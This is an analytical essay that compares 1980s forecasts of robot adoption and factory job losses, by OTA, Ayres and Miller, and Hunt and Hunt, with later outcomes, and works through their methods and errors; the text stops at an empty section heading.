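# What 1980s technology assessments of factory automation got right and wrong

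## Why the studies were made and what they tried to predict

Technology assessments of factory automation were mostly American studies of how robots and computer-controlled machines would affect manufacturing work. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, published several between 1981 and 1987. University engineers, economists and trade unions produced others. Some studies included numerical job forecasts for 1990, 2000 or, in one case, 2025. Those dates have all passed, so anyone can compare the forecasts with what happened. The comparison is useful now because researchers use closely related methods to forecast the effect of artificial intelligence on employment.

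### Recession, imports and the robot revolution

The forecasters worked during a very bad time for American factories. Unemployment reached 10.8 per cent at the end of 1982, the highest rate since the Second World War, with twelve million people out of work (Urquhart and Hewson, 1983, *Unemployment continued to rise in 1982 as recession deepened*, Bureau of Labor Statistics). Manufacturing employment fell from 20.3 million in the third quarter of 1981 to 18.2 million in the last quarter of 1982. The unemployment rate among car workers was 24 per cent, up from 3.8 per cent in early 1978.

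Robots had almost nothing to do with the loss of 2.1 million manufacturing jobs in little more than a year. Urquhart and Hewson pointed to high interest rates, weak demand, imports and industries that had invested too little for years. Ayres and Miller (1981), in *The Impacts of Industrial Robots*, put the number of robots in the United States at nearly 5,500 at the end of 1981. A rule of thumb in the car industry at the time was that each robot eliminated 1.7 jobs. By that rule, all the robots in the country had eliminated about 9,400 jobs. This estimate leaves out other computer-controlled machines, which were far more common than robots. But the car industry, where almost one worker in four was unemployed, was also the largest user of robots, so it was easy to connect robots with unemployment.

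The studies were also a response to foreign competition. American manufacturers had lost ground at home and abroad through the 1970s and early 1980s, mainly to Japanese firms, and popular opinion blamed the difference in labour costs. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984) describes the debate that followed. Advocates of automation argued that American firms had to automate or move production overseas, so automation would save more jobs than it eliminated. Opponents expected mass unemployment and a retraining crisis. OTA complained that the rhetoric on both sides made the technology hard to assess.

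The press preferred dramatic examples. *The Robot Revolution* (Friedrich, 1980), a TIME cover story, described Chrysler's Jefferson plant in Detroit, where 50 robots welded car frames on the kind of line that had once employed 200 welders. Output had risen by almost 20 per cent. The example was real, but welding car frames was close to the ideal job for a robot of that period. Claims about the whole economy had less evidence behind them. Business Week reported in 1981 that factory and office automation could affect 45 million jobs, 45 per cent of the total. A year later it quoted a consultant who expected the factory workforce to shrink by 20 to 25 per cent within a decade. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation and the Workplace* (1983) reprinted both figures and concluded that there was no accepted method for making such forecasts reliably.

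### What the machines were

OTA used the term "programmable automation" for computer-based tools for designing products, making them and managing the factory. Older "hard" automation did one job for one product, so it was economical only in very large production runs. A programmable machine can do a different job when someone changes its instructions. This made automation practical for a large part of manufacturing, because many factories make their goods in batches of a few dozen to a few hundred, too few to justify a special-purpose machine.

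Robots got most of the attention, though they were a small part of factory automation. An industrial robot is a reprogrammable mechanical arm that moves parts or tools through a set sequence of motions. It has a gripper or tool at its end and a controller that stores the instructions. Estimates of the number of robots in Japan ranged from 3,000 to more than 47,000, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Exploratory Workshop on the Social Impacts of Robotics* (1982), partly because simple robots are hard to distinguish from ordinary machinery for moving materials.

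A numerically controlled machine tool cuts or forms metal by following coded instructions, and manufacturers had been using such tools since the 1950s. Computer-aided design is, at its simplest, an electronic drawing board; fuller versions let engineers analyse a part before anyone makes it. A flexible manufacturing system is a group of machine tools, linked by automatic handling and run by a central computer, that can make several different parts. Nearly all such systems were still prototypes in 1984. OTA's staff thought the big gains would come from linking these technologies, so that design data could guide the machine tools and robots on the factory floor. Savings in materials and half-finished stock could then exceed savings in labour.

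Ayres and Miller, both at Carnegie-Mellon University, listed what the robots on the market in 1981 could do. The machines could handle up to 150 kilograms, return to a position within 0.3 millimetres and run for about 400 hours between failures. They did spot welding and spray painting, stacked goods on pallets, and loaded and unloaded metal-shaping machines. Six companies, three of them in the car industry, owned almost 30 per cent of the robots.

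The great weakness of robots at the time was that someone had to specify the task completely in advance. A child can put a nut on a screw when told to, but a robot needed instructions for how to hold each piece and what path to follow to avoid hitting anything. Picking a standard part out of a bin is trivial for a person, but it was extremely difficult for a machine that could barely detect objects by sight or touch. Companies got around this by removing variation from the workplace, which is possible on a welding line but much less so in a repair shop. Forecasts of the jobs robots would take therefore depended largely on guesses about how soon sensors and software would let a robot handle a part lying at the wrong angle.

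### The agency Congress asked

Congress created OTA in October 1972 to give its members early warning of the good and bad effects of new technology. The agency produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Its work on robots began with a workshop on 31 July 1981 for researchers, robot makers, robot users and union officials. Requests for a full assessment came from the Joint Economic Committee, two Senate committees (Labor and Human Resources; Commerce, Science, and Transportation) and the House Subcommittee on Labor Standards. The requests reflected worry about jobs, as did the hearings that congressional committees held in 1982 and 1983 on subjects from robotics research to plant closings.

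Congress cut off funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, during a wider effort to shrink the government, before the agency could check its longer-range claims. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* lists around 200 staff and a budget of $22 million at the time. Critics had called OTA's reports slow and costly, and some saw bias in them, but the main charge was that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes the Senate Republican Policy Committee's argument that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of OTA's duties. Congress never repealed the statute that created OTA, so the agency still exists in law, without money or staff.

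### One factory, three numbers

"Jobs lost to robots" can mean several things. A hypothetical steel cabinet factory has 200 workers, 40 of them welders, and buys robots that do the work of 20 welders. Gross displacement is 20, the number of jobs whose tasks the robots have taken over, but this doesn't necessarily put anyone out of work. During the year, eight other employees retire or quit, and welders move into their posts. Four more welders move into new jobs programming and maintaining the robots. The remaining eight are laid off, so the factory ends the year with 184 workers, 16 fewer than it started with. The number of jobs lost could correctly be given as 20 (gross displacement), 8 (layoffs) or 16 (the net fall in employment).

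Those figures are for a factory that sells no more cabinets than before. Suppose instead that the robots make cabinets cheaper and orders rise by an eighth. If staffing rises in proportion, the factory needs 207 people, seven more than it had at the start. It lays off nobody, even though the robots still do the work of at least 20 welders. If the extra orders come from a rival without robots, which then cuts 15 jobs, and the robots' manufacturer hires five people, the three firms together lose three jobs. If the cabinets replace imports instead, the country gains 12 jobs and the job losses occur at a factory abroad.

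The net employment effect is the change in total jobs, after accounting for jobs lost, jobs created and changes in output, compared with what would have happened without the machines. Nobody can observe that alternative. The cabinet factory, for example, might have closed without its robots, in which case the robots that reduced its workforce to 184 also saved those 184 jobs.

Whether displacement turns into layoffs depends heavily on diffusion, the spread of a technology among the firms that could use it. In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment summarised the usual view among economists, which was that diffusion is slow because firms do not scrap working equipment early. On this view, workers retire or leave in the meantime, so fewer have to be laid off. Printing did not fit this view well. In West Germany the number of printers fell by 21.3 per cent between 1970 and 1977, while output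 per hour rose by 43.5 per cent. If hours per printer stayed about the same, the trade's output grew by roughly 13 per cent, so rising output does not always prevent job losses.

### How the forecasters went about it

OTA's staff sorted the forecasts then in circulation into engineering estimates and economic estimates. An engineering estimate starts with a machine's output. For a welding robot, the forecaster works out how many welders would make as many welds in the same time, then multiplies by the number of robots to get gross displacement. An exposure estimate counts the jobs machines *could* do, whether or not anyone buys the machines. For example, an internal General Electric study found that the company could technically replace half of its 37,000 assembly workers, though officials were quick to add that they had no plans to do so.

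An economic estimate starts from demand. The forecaster projects what the country will buy, which industries will make it and how much labour each will need. The usual tool is an input-output model, which tabulates what industries buy from one another and how much labour they use per unit of output. Unlike a count of welds, this approach can address net employment. But its labour figures often come from surveys of factories before the new machines arrived, so it can miss how those machines change the labour needed. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that a sound forecast of unemployment needed both kinds of estimate, along with a study of who would be looking for jobs.

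Ayres and Miller went to companies that already used robots. Researchers at the W. E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research in Michigan began by estimating how many robots industry would buy. Wassily Leontief, who had won the Nobel Prize in economics for input-output analysis, built a model of the whole economy with Faye Duchin at New York University. The United Auto Workers union projected its own membership. GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, mostly collected opinions by interviewing academics, unions, trade associations and computer manufacturers, and said it had left most of the material unverified.

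| Year | Authors | Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Ayres and Miller | Survey of firms that used robots | 2025 |
| 1981 | United Auto Workers | Projection of union membership in the car industry | 1990 |
| 1983 | Upjohn Institute researchers | Forecast of the robot stock, then of jobs replaced | 1990 |
| 1984 | Office of Technology Assessment | Workshops, case studies, site visits and expert judgement | 1990 for jobs, after 2000 for technology |
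| 1984, as a book in 1986 | Leontief and Duchin | Input-output model | 2000 |

### What counts as being right

As another hypothetical example, suppose a forecaster predicted in 1982 that robots would eliminate 100,000 welding jobs by 1990, because each robot does the work of two welders, provided that the economy grew normally. This forecast contains a quantity, a date, a direction, a mechanism and a condition, and some of these can be right while others are wrong. If 100,000 welding jobs did vanish by 1990, but industry had bought only 10,000 welding robots, then by the forecaster's own ratio the robots would explain 20,000 of the lost jobs, and something else, perhaps imports, would explain the rest. The forecast would have given the right number for the wrong reason, and anyone who relied on that reasoning for the next decade would have been misled.

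A forecaster can also understand exactly how a machine replaces a worker and still be fifteen years early, usually by misjudging how quickly factories will adopt it. This is a different failure from predicting something that never happens, but it is still serious for a government, which may retrain people for jobs that do not exist yet.

The direction of a change is the easiest part to predict, so getting it right deserves the least credit, especially when an occupation was already shrinking. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics reviewed its own record, it found that it could predict the direction of change for broad groups of workers better than the size of change for narrow ones. In line with that finding, OTA's staff mostly forecast directions in 1984, saying that good data for precise quantities did not exist. This was honest, but it also made their report harder to prove wrong.

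Forecasts that depend on conditions are harder to judge. The forecast about welders assumes normal economic growth, so if that growth doesn't occur, the forecast is untested, and its author deserves neither blame for the miss nor credit for the caution. Other claims are too vague for any outcome to disprove, such as Business Week's claim that automation "could" affect 45 million jobs. A typist counts as affected whether a word processor eliminates the job or leaves both the job and the pay unchanged.

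## Asking robot users which jobs robots could do

Ayres and Miller wanted something more definite than talk of jobs that automation "could affect", so they got percentages from companies with direct experience of robots. In April 1981, researchers in a student project at Carnegie-Mellon surveyed the members of the Robot Institute of America, a trade association of robot makers and users. Firms estimated what share of the jobs in each occupation a robot could do. Ayres and Miller used the answers to calculate national totals, then suggested that robots might replace almost all semi-skilled factory workers by 2025.

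### Sixteen answers

The firms gave two estimates for each occupation. One was for robots like those already on sale, which Ayres and Miller called Level I, and the other was for the next generation, Level II, which would have rudimentary sight or touch. A Level I robot could paint a car door if the door always hung in the same place, while a Level II robot might cope with a door a few centimetres off.

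The question did not mention what the robots would cost, or whether and when the firm planned to buy any. The answers are therefore estimates of exposure, meaning how much of the work robots could do. Firms were reluctant to discuss their actual plans, which they regarded as trade secrets.

According to *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (Hunt and Hunt, 1983), the questionnaire listed 32 occupations that Ayres and Miller had picked as the most likely candidates for robots. Only 16 firms supplied job estimates, and some of them skipped occupations. The researchers weighted the answers by firm size, using six size classes.

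The firms' estimates varied widely. They estimated that Level I robots could do between 10 and 60 per cent of welders' jobs, and Level II robots between 10 and 90 per cent. For operators of numerically controlled machine tools, the Level I estimates ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, with a weighted average of only 20. Ayres and Miller attributed the spread to differences in products, length of production runs and managers' experience with robots. That is plausible, since welders in a car plant and welders in a shipyard do very different work. But it also means that the average depends heavily on which 16 firms replied.

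It is hard to say which way the sample was biased. Members of a robot trade association had presumably seen robots work and might have overestimated them, but they also had a reason to keep their estimates low, because they had unions to worry about. The survey also asked firms to rank their motives for using robots. Of the 38 that did, half already used robots and half were considering them, and both groups ranked lower labour costs first. Many users said that a robot would not pay for itself without a dramatic cut in direct labour. Improved quality and flexibility mattered less, partly because financial analysts found such benefits "nebulous".

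### From percentages to millions

Multiplying a percentage by the number of people in the occupation gives a number of jobs. *Robotics and the Conservation of Human Resources* (Ayres and Miller, 1982) listed 400,629 welders and flame cutters in American manufacturing in 1980, from Bureau of Labor Statistics data. The weighted average for Level I robots was 27 per cent, or about 108,000 jobs. The same calculation for four large groups gives the following results.

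| Occupation | Workers in 1980 | Level I share | Level I jobs | Level II share | Level II jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production painters | 106,178 | 44% | 47,000 | 66% | 70,000 |
| Welders and flame cutters | 400,629 | 27% | 108,000 | 49% | 196,000 |
| Metalworking machine operators | 1,069,540 | 20% | 214,000 | 50% | 535,000 |
| Assemblers | 1,661,150 | 10% | 166,000 | 30% | 498,000 |

Assemblers affect the total far more than painters, even though painters have the highest percentages, because each percentage point of assemblers represents more than 16,000 jobs. The firms' disagreement also looks worse in jobs than in percentages. Level I robots could do 40,000 welding jobs according to the lowest answer and 240,000 according to the highest.

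The survey mainly covered metalworking, the industries that turn metal into cars, machinery and electrical goods, because nearly all the Institute's members belonged to them. Just under three million people in those industries held the kinds of job that the firms had marked as most suitable for robots. Ayres and Miller calculated that Level I robots could replace nearly half a million of these workers, and Level II robots about one million.

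Ayres and Miller then extended the result to the rest of manufacturing. Half a million is a sixth of three million, and one million is a third. The same fractions of all eight million operatives, the census term for semi-skilled production workers, would be about 1.3 million and 2.7 million. They published one million and three million, evidently rounding. They thought the displacement would take at least twenty years.

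Most of the three million jobs come from extending the estimates to industries outside metalworking. The four groups in the table add up to only 1.3 million Level II jobs, even though the counts cover all of manufacturing. Most of the rest has to come from the 4.2 million people who operated other kinds of machine, half of whom would account for another 2.1 million jobs. Almost four-fifths of the 4.2 million worked outside metalworking, in industries such as food and textiles. The estimate therefore assumes that a robot could take over a loom or a bottling line about as easily as a lathe, which metalworking firms were in no position to judge.

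In the 1982 article, the totals rose to 1.5 million jobs for Level I and about four million for Level II. They rose because Ayres and Miller had added skilled metalworkers and labourers to the operatives, which increased the number of workers considered from eight million to 10.4 million. The Level II share stayed at around 38 per cent. A reader who compared only the two sets of totals could have concluded that the outlook for factory workers had become much worse in a year, although only the group of workers counted had changed.

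The three million Level II jobs include the one million that Level I robots could already do. Hunt and Hunt, summarising the 1981 numbers, wrote that four million jobs were open to robots, apparently because they added the two figures together.

### What a percentage of jobs leaves out

"Half of welding jobs" could mean either that a robot can do all the work of half the welders or that it can do half the work of every welder. Suppose each welder spends the morning on long straight seams, which a robot can manage, and the afternoon on awkward repairs, which it can't. A factory with ten welders can give the seams to robots and keep five people for the repairs, but a workshop with one welder still needs that welder. Ayres and Miller knew that people would keep doing some tasks within the exposed occupations for many years, but a single percentage for each occupation cannot show how those tasks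 would divide into jobs.

These estimates also leave out cost. Ayres (1987) reported in *Future Trends in Factory Automation* that engineering a new application could cost up to twice as much as the robot, which put off small firms and first-time buyers. It was also much harder to find useful work for a robot in an old plant than to design a new plant around one. A job in an old workshop could therefore be safe for decades even if a robot was technically able to do all of it.

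*Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1984 report, described similar evidence from a West German study of an earlier technology, numerically controlled machine tools. The number of jobs the tools could have replaced and the number they did replace both fell between 1973 and 1979, and layoffs were negligible. Early buyers had wanted to expand, while later buyers were more often small firms that were replacing worn-out equipment and had less labour to save. An estimate based on a machine's first users, like the one from the Carnegie-Mellon survey, may therefore overstate the effect on everyone else.

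### "At least twenty years"

H. Allan Hunt and Timothy Hunt, the Upjohn Institute researchers who later forecast robot purchases up to 1990, had a more basic objection. They did not see how anyone could base policy on Ayres and Miller's estimates, which described theoretical displacement at no particular time. They also doubted that production methods were as uniform across industries and firm sizes as the extrapolation required. They were most annoyed that Ayres and Miller had used the estimates to attack public training programmes, accusing vocational schools and government forecasters of preparing people for obsolete work. Hunt and Hunt replied that a job that might disappear at some undefined date is not obsolete today, and that Ayres and Miller had offered no evidence about the occupations that would replace it.

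Ayres and Miller's warning had some value even without a date, because a school-leaver choosing a trade has forty years of work ahead. But welding courses are short, and ten good years would repay one many times over. Whether to take the course depends on whether the jobs go in five years or in thirty, and "at least twenty years" is only a lower limit. Hunt and Hunt were right that this isn't enough to justify closing a training programme.

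Whether displacement leads to layoffs also depends on the date. Three million jobs over twenty years is 150,000 a year, or a little under 2 per cent of eight million operatives. Ayres and Miller thought normal departures probably could not absorb that many job losses, because only 1 to 3 per cent of metalworkers left their workplaces for reasons other than layoff. They seem to have read those figures as yearly rates, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated turnover by the month, and the "annual average" was the average of twelve monthly rates. A rate of 2 per cent a month comes to about 24 per cent a year, more than ten times the rate needed to absorb the losses.

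The turnover figures do not settle the matter, since the same few posts may fall vacant repeatedly while older workers stay put, and a national average is no help to workers in a town with one factory. Ayres and Miller also noted that between two-thirds and three-quarters of operatives and labourers were under 45, so ordinary retirement would remove barely a third of them by 2000. Still, the turnover figures support the opposite of Ayres and Miller's conclusion. Hunt and Hunt thought voluntary departures would be enough even in the car industry.

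Ayres and Miller were fairly open about the limits of the exercise. They acknowledged that the survey was incomplete and, in a passage that Hunt and Hunt quote, described the totals as a way to get "a feeling of how many people will be involved". They said that counting exposed jobs did not address the critical question of what robots would do to employment across the whole economy, and that they had no idea how many displaced workers other industries could absorb. These caveats are good, but they fit poorly with the confident advice about what young people should and shouldn't learn.

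### The forecast for 2025

In the 1981 report, Ayres and Miller wrote that it was "conceivable" that by 2025 robots more sophisticated than Level II would replace almost all operative jobs in manufacturing, about 8 per cent of the workforce, along with some routine jobs elsewhere. This is the report's best-known claim, but it was their own guess rather than an estimate from the firms surveyed.

The date was not very firm either. The same sentence in the 1982 article gives "the year 2010 or so", fifteen years earlier, without explanation, although another article by the same authors that year kept 2025. By 1987 Ayres was more cautious about robots. He wrote that market forecasts for automation had been "consistently over optimistic", and that robots would not replace all operatives for at least three or four decades, or until 2017 at the earliest. Yet he also thought it quite clear that direct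 factory labour would shrink to an insignificant level before the second or third decade of the twenty-first century.

The forecast that almost no operatives' jobs would remain in manufacturing was wrong. In 1980 American manufacturing had about 14.3 million production workers, a category that includes craft workers and labourers as well as operatives. In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about nine million. That is a fall of more than a third, though part of it comes from changes in which industries the government classes as manufacturing. Even if all 5.3 million lost jobs had been operatives' jobs, 2.7 million of the original eight million, about a third, would remain. In reality, many of the lost jobs belonged to other workers. Assemblers alone still number well over a million.

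The fall also does not show that robots did even part of what Ayres and Miller expected, because imports or weak demand may explain much of it.

Welding is a clearer test, since Ayres and Miller singled it out. If Level II robots had done everything the firms thought possible, and nothing else had changed, about 204,000 of the 400,629 welding jobs would have remained. In the mid-2020s the Bureau counted rather more than 400,000 welders, cutters, solderers and brazers. The categories don't match exactly, because the modern one includes solderers and brazers and covers every industry, but there is no sign that the occupation has halved or is about to vanish.

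The 49 per cent estimate could still be right. Robots may well be able to do half of the welding that people did in 1980, and the demand for welding may have grown. An exposure estimate doesn't predict that demand, so a count of welders can't refute it. No outcome can refute the claim that something was "conceivable" by 2025, either.

Ayres and Miller treated this as more than a possibility. They called it an "important conclusion" that young people would have to learn skills other than welding and machining. In fiscal year 1978, public vocational programmes had 205,486 students in welding and cutting, by far the largest group in the metalworking trades, and Ayres and Miller took this as a sign that the schools had not understood what was coming. They also criticised the government's *Occupational Outlook Handbook* for predicting in 1981 that the need for welders would increase. If employment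 has only held steady, the handbook was too optimistic, but it was closer than they were. Someone who learned to weld at 20 in 1981 turned 64 in 2025 and could have spent a whole career in the trade.

### Sensors, the Great Lakes and the typing pool

Ayres and Miller did better when they explained what robots could not do. In 1981 they gave specific reasons why robots could not do existing assembly jobs: robots had trouble picking parts out of a bin, no gripper could handle many different parts, and without better programming languages each new task took too long to set up. A company could design a new plant around some of these limits, but they still applied to its existing assembly lines.

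Sensors were supposed to remove these obstacles, but Ayres and Miller saw that a robot would need to interpret the camera's images as well as record them. Ayres described the vision systems of the mid-1970s as able to detect "blobs" and classify them by shape. Systems that could distinguish shades of grey reached the market in the early 1980s, but most applications still needed expensive engineering. The first practical assembly robots appeared only after 1980, and seven years later few factories had adopted them. This evidence suggests that the 16 firms had good reason to give assemblers the lowest Level I percentage of any large group.

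In 1987 Ayres added that robots would not reach their full potential until people could talk to them in ordinary language, and that this would not be practical until well after 2000. This forecast was better than the one about factory labour, and it came from thinking about a particular technical problem instead of extending a trend.

The regional warning was also sound. Almost half of all production workers in the main metalworking industries lived in five Great Lakes states (Illinois, Indiana, Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin), New York and California. A change that was manageable for the country could therefore be very hard on Detroit or Cleveland. Ayres and Miller warned in 1982 that seniority rules might protect older workers only until a whole plant closed. Everyone would then start again at the bottom somewhere else and be first in line for the next layoff. New jobs would appear mostly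 in the South and West, at lower wages. Non-white workers were 11 per cent of the national workforce but more than 16 per cent of semi-skilled and unskilled factory workers, so job losses would fall disproportionately on them.

The industrial Midwest did lose factory jobs on a large scale. Ayres and Miller deserve credit for looking at regions as well as the national total, but somewhat less for their theory of robots, because they expected the same states to suffer whether American firms automated or failed to automate and lost out to foreign competitors.

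Ayres and Miller's most accurate prediction was that the spread of robots would be less dramatic than the effect of office automation over the same period. The United States had about a million typists in 1980. By the mid-2020s the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only tens of thousands of typists and word processor operators, while the number of welders had barely changed. Ayres and Miller made this prediction without survey data, since they had asked only about factory occupations. They also correctly expected most new jobs to arise outside manufacturing, but they were less accurate about where, giving undersea and space exploration as examples.

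## Forecasts of how many robots would be bought and how many jobs they would replace

Ayres and Miller's estimates had no date because the firms they surveyed did not say when they would buy robots. Other forecasters began by forecasting purchases, which gave their estimates a date. They were wrong mainly about the number of robots. The best-known forecasts of how many industrial robots would be in use in the United States were all too high, including one by two researchers who thought the other forecasts were exaggerated.

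### Forecasts for 1990

Many of the people who forecast how many robots would be in use in the early 1980s sold robots or advised investors. Joseph Engelberger, president of Unimation, the largest American robot maker, expected growth of 35 per cent a year. Laura Conigliaro analysed the industry for Prudential-Bache Securities, and Paul Aron for Daiwa Securities. The Robot Institute of America, the trade association whose members Ayres and Miller had surveyed, also published a forecast.

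Donald Smith and Richard Wilson ran a Delphi survey for the University of Michigan and the Society of Manufacturing Engineers. In a Delphi survey, a panel of experts answers repeated rounds of questions and sees the group's answers between rounds. In theory, the group's opinion will be better than any one member's. The survey had between 36 and 60 participants, up to 90 per cent of them from companies that used robots. After three rounds, the panel had not reached the level of agreement that the method normally requires.

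The panel forecast the market in dollars, so Hunt and Hunt converted its forecast into a number of robots. The panel expected a market of nearly $2 billion in 1990 or 1991, with about half spent on robots and the rest on the equipment around them. At $30,000 per robot, $1 billion would buy about 33,000 robots in a year.

Hunt and Hunt began their study at the request of a Michigan state committee that needed to know which jobs to train people for. They forecast a national stock of 50,000 to 100,000 robots and called the upper figure a maximum, whereas most other forecasters thought about 100,000 was the likely result.

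The United States had about 37,000 robots in 1991, according to *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times.

| Forecaster | Robots in use in 1990 | Multiple of the 1991 count |
|---|---|---|
| Engelberger | 150,000 | 4.1 |
| Michigan Delphi survey | 150,000 | 4.1 |
| Conigliaro | 122,000 | 3.3 |
| Aron | 94,000 to 95,000 | 2.6 |
| Robot Institute of America | 75,000 to 100,000 | 2.0 to 2.7 |
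| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000 to 100,000 | 1.4 to 2.7 |

The desire to sell robots doesn't explain the errors very well. The trade association stood to gain from a high forecast, yet its forecast was lower than Conigliaro's and far lower than that of the Delphi panel, most of whose members were robot buyers.

A weak economy doesn't explain the overestimates either. Hunt and Hunt tied their low forecast to economic growth of 2 per cent a year and their high forecast, 100,000 robots, to growth of 3.5 per cent. The American economy grew by roughly 4 per cent a year from 1982 to 1990, yet the number of robots in use ended up a quarter below their low forecast.

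### Eight years of compound growth

Hunt and Hunt used a compound growth calculation to show why a single forecast of the number of robots in 1990 would be misleading. They started with about 6,800 robots at the end of 1982. Growth of 30 per cent a year would multiply that stock by 8.2 over eight years, to 55,470, while growth of 40 per cent would multiply it by 14.8, to 100,354. The difference of ten percentage points, which nobody in 1982 could have ruled out, nearly doubles the 1990 total.

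If the count of 37,000 applies to the end of 1990, the actual growth rate was about 24 per cent, but growth was far from constant. *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration* (Tani 1987) gives yearly counts for the United States and seven other countries. The American counts appear below next to the two growth paths.

| Year | Growth of 30% a year | Growth of 40% a year | Reported stock |
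|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 6,800 | 6,800 | 6,250 |
| 1983 | 8,840 | 9,520 | 9,387 |
| 1984 | 11,492 | 13,328 | 14,550 |
| 1985 | 14,940 | 18,659 | 20,000 |
| 1990 | 55,470 | 100,354 | about 37,000 |

In 1985 Hunt and Hunt's forecast looked too cautious, since the stock of robots was already above their high path. Growth in the stock then fell from 47 per cent a year to about 13 per cent. American industry added more than 5,000 robots in 1985, but an average of only 3,400 a year over the next five years. The figure of 20,000 looks like a rounded estimate, so the change may have been less abrupt than it appears in the table, but orders and sales also fell in the later 1980s.

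Tani made the same mistake with better statistics. He assumed that robot density, the number of robots per thousand manufacturing workers, followed the same curve in six countries, each some years behind Japan. His equation was log(density) = A + b + at, where *b* reflects how far the country lags Japan, *t* is the year and *a* is a shared growth rate. It accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the data. He estimated that the shared growth rate was 47 per cent a year and that the United States was 4.3 years behind Japan.

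Tani thought the lags would be useful for prediction. If the lag between the two countries had held, the United States would have reached Japan's 1985 density, 7.5 robots per thousand workers, in about 1990. With 19.3 million manufacturing workers, it would have had about 145,000 robots, nearly four times the actual number. The good fit showed that the countries had followed similar curves up to 1985, but it did not guarantee that any of them would continue to do so.

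Hunt and Hunt had a better basis for a forecast in their own book, which reported how fast two earlier technologies had spread. The number of digital computers in the country grew from 7,600 in 1961 to 56,800 eight years later, and the number of numerically controlled machine tools grew from 8,100 in 1965 to 26,700 eight years later. If 6,800 robots had multiplied as quickly as the computers over the eight years to 1990, there would have been about 51,000, and at the machine tools' rate there would have been about 22,000. The actual number in 1990 was almost exactly halfway between the two.

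Hitting the midpoint was partly luck, but the comparison should still have led Hunt and Hunt to lower their forecast. They considered numerically controlled machine tools the technology most similar to robots. They also explained that computers were easier to adopt because a computer that does the accounts can run separately from the production line, while a robot has to become part of it. Yet their *minimum* forecast for robots was roughly what they would have got by assuming that robots would spread as fast as computers.

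### From robots to jobs

Hunt and Hunt divided their forecast by industry and type of work. For example, they expected the car industry to have between 3,200 and 4,100 welding robots in 1990. Their interviews with robot makers and users suggested that a robot replaces one worker per shift, because it works at about human speed. They assumed two shifts a day, so each robot would eliminate two jobs. The welding robots would eliminate 6,400 to 8,200 jobs in total, equal to 15 to 20 per cent of the 41,159 welders in the car industry in 1980.

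The same steps gave the following shares for other jobs.

| Work | Share of 1980 jobs replaced by 1990, car industry | Share replaced, other manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Painting | 27 to 37% | 7 to 12% |
| Welding | 15 to 20% | 3 to 6% |
| Loading and unloading machines | 12 to 20% | 3 to 7% |
| Assembly | 5 to 10% | 1 to 2% |
| All employment | 4 to 6% | 0 to 1% |

Hunt and Hunt forecast that robots would displace 100,000 to 200,000 jobs by 1990, or at most 1 per cent of manufacturing employment. This was gross displacement, and they did not expect it to cause many layoffs. They also compared it with the effect of ordinary productivity growth. If output per worker rose by 2.1 per cent a year, as it had in the late 1970s, and output stayed the same, manufacturing would need 4.6 million fewer workers by 1990. Robots would account for between 2 and 4 per cent of that reduction.

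The ratio of two jobs per robot was a reasonable but uncertain guess. William Tanner and William Adolfson, who studied robots in car plants for the Department of Transportation, estimated that a new robot replaced 0.9 workers, rising to 1.2 by 1990. Some robots don't replace workers because they take over from older automatic machinery, serve as spares at the end of a welding line, or, eventually, replace worn-out robots. The number of shifts matters more than any of these, since a factory that runs one shift loses half as many jobs per robot as one that runs two.

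At two jobs per robot, the actual stock of 37,000 robots would have replaced 74,000 jobs, a quarter below the bottom of the forecast range. Nobody counted the jobs those robots actually replaced, so the ratio is unconfirmed.

### The jobs that robots would create

Hunt and Hunt expected robots to create between 32,000 and 64,000 jobs by 1990, about one for every three they eliminated.

| Where the jobs would be | Low | High |
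|---|---|---|
| Robot manufacturers | 8,700 | 17,400 |
| Their direct suppliers | 8,091 | 16,182 |
| Engineering of robot systems | 5,297 | 10,594 |
| Maintenance in factories that use robots | 10,000 | 20,000 |

To estimate jobs at robot manufacturers, they divided sales per employee, about $90,000, by the average price of a robot, about $70,000. This gave 1.3 robots per employee a year, which they raised to 1.6 by 1990 to allow for productivity growth. They divided expected sales of 14,175 to 28,350 robots by 1.6 to get the number of jobs. They estimated jobs at suppliers with a short-cut formula, M = wⱼ / (1 − w), where *wⱼ* is the share of its sales that the robot industry spends on materials (40 per cent) and *w* is the average for all manufacturing (57 per cent). The result is 0.93 supplier jobs for each job at a robot manufacturer. To estimate maintenance jobs, they used Tanner and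 Adolfson's standard of one technician per ten robots per shift.

The low sales figure is mistaken because it is just half the high one. When the stock of robots grows more slowly, sales in the final year are also a smaller share of that stock. Growth from 6,800 to 50,000 robots at a constant rate implies sales of about 11,000 in 1990, not 14,175. The low estimate for the manufacturers was therefore nearly 30 per cent too high, even if the forecast of the stock had been right.

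More importantly, about two-thirds of the new jobs depended on that year's sales. A robot does a welder's work for ten years or more, but the factory that built it needs new orders to keep its own workers. When sales slow down, many of the new jobs disappear without the old ones coming back.

Most of the jobs forecast at robot manufacturers did not appear. American robot companies employed 1,345 people in 1989, according to the *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (BXA). This was less than a sixth of Hunt and Hunt's low forecast for 1990. They had warned that their figure was probably too high and that robots bought in America might come from Japan or Europe, but their calculation assumed that imports and exports would balance.

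Hunt and Hunt were more perceptive about the kind of work involved. They expected more than half of the new jobs to require at least two years of college, while the jobs robots eliminated would be semi-skilled or unskilled. Only 8,500 to 17,000 of the new jobs would be comparable factory jobs, so very few displaced welders could expect to weld for a robot company. Maintenance work in car plants would not go to college graduates, because union electricians were already doing it after three months or less of extra training. Hunt and Hunt worried that community colleges, attracted by a glamorous subject, would train too many robot technicians. By their staffing standard, 37,000 robots would require about 7,400 maintenance workers nationwide.

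### Why adoption would be slow

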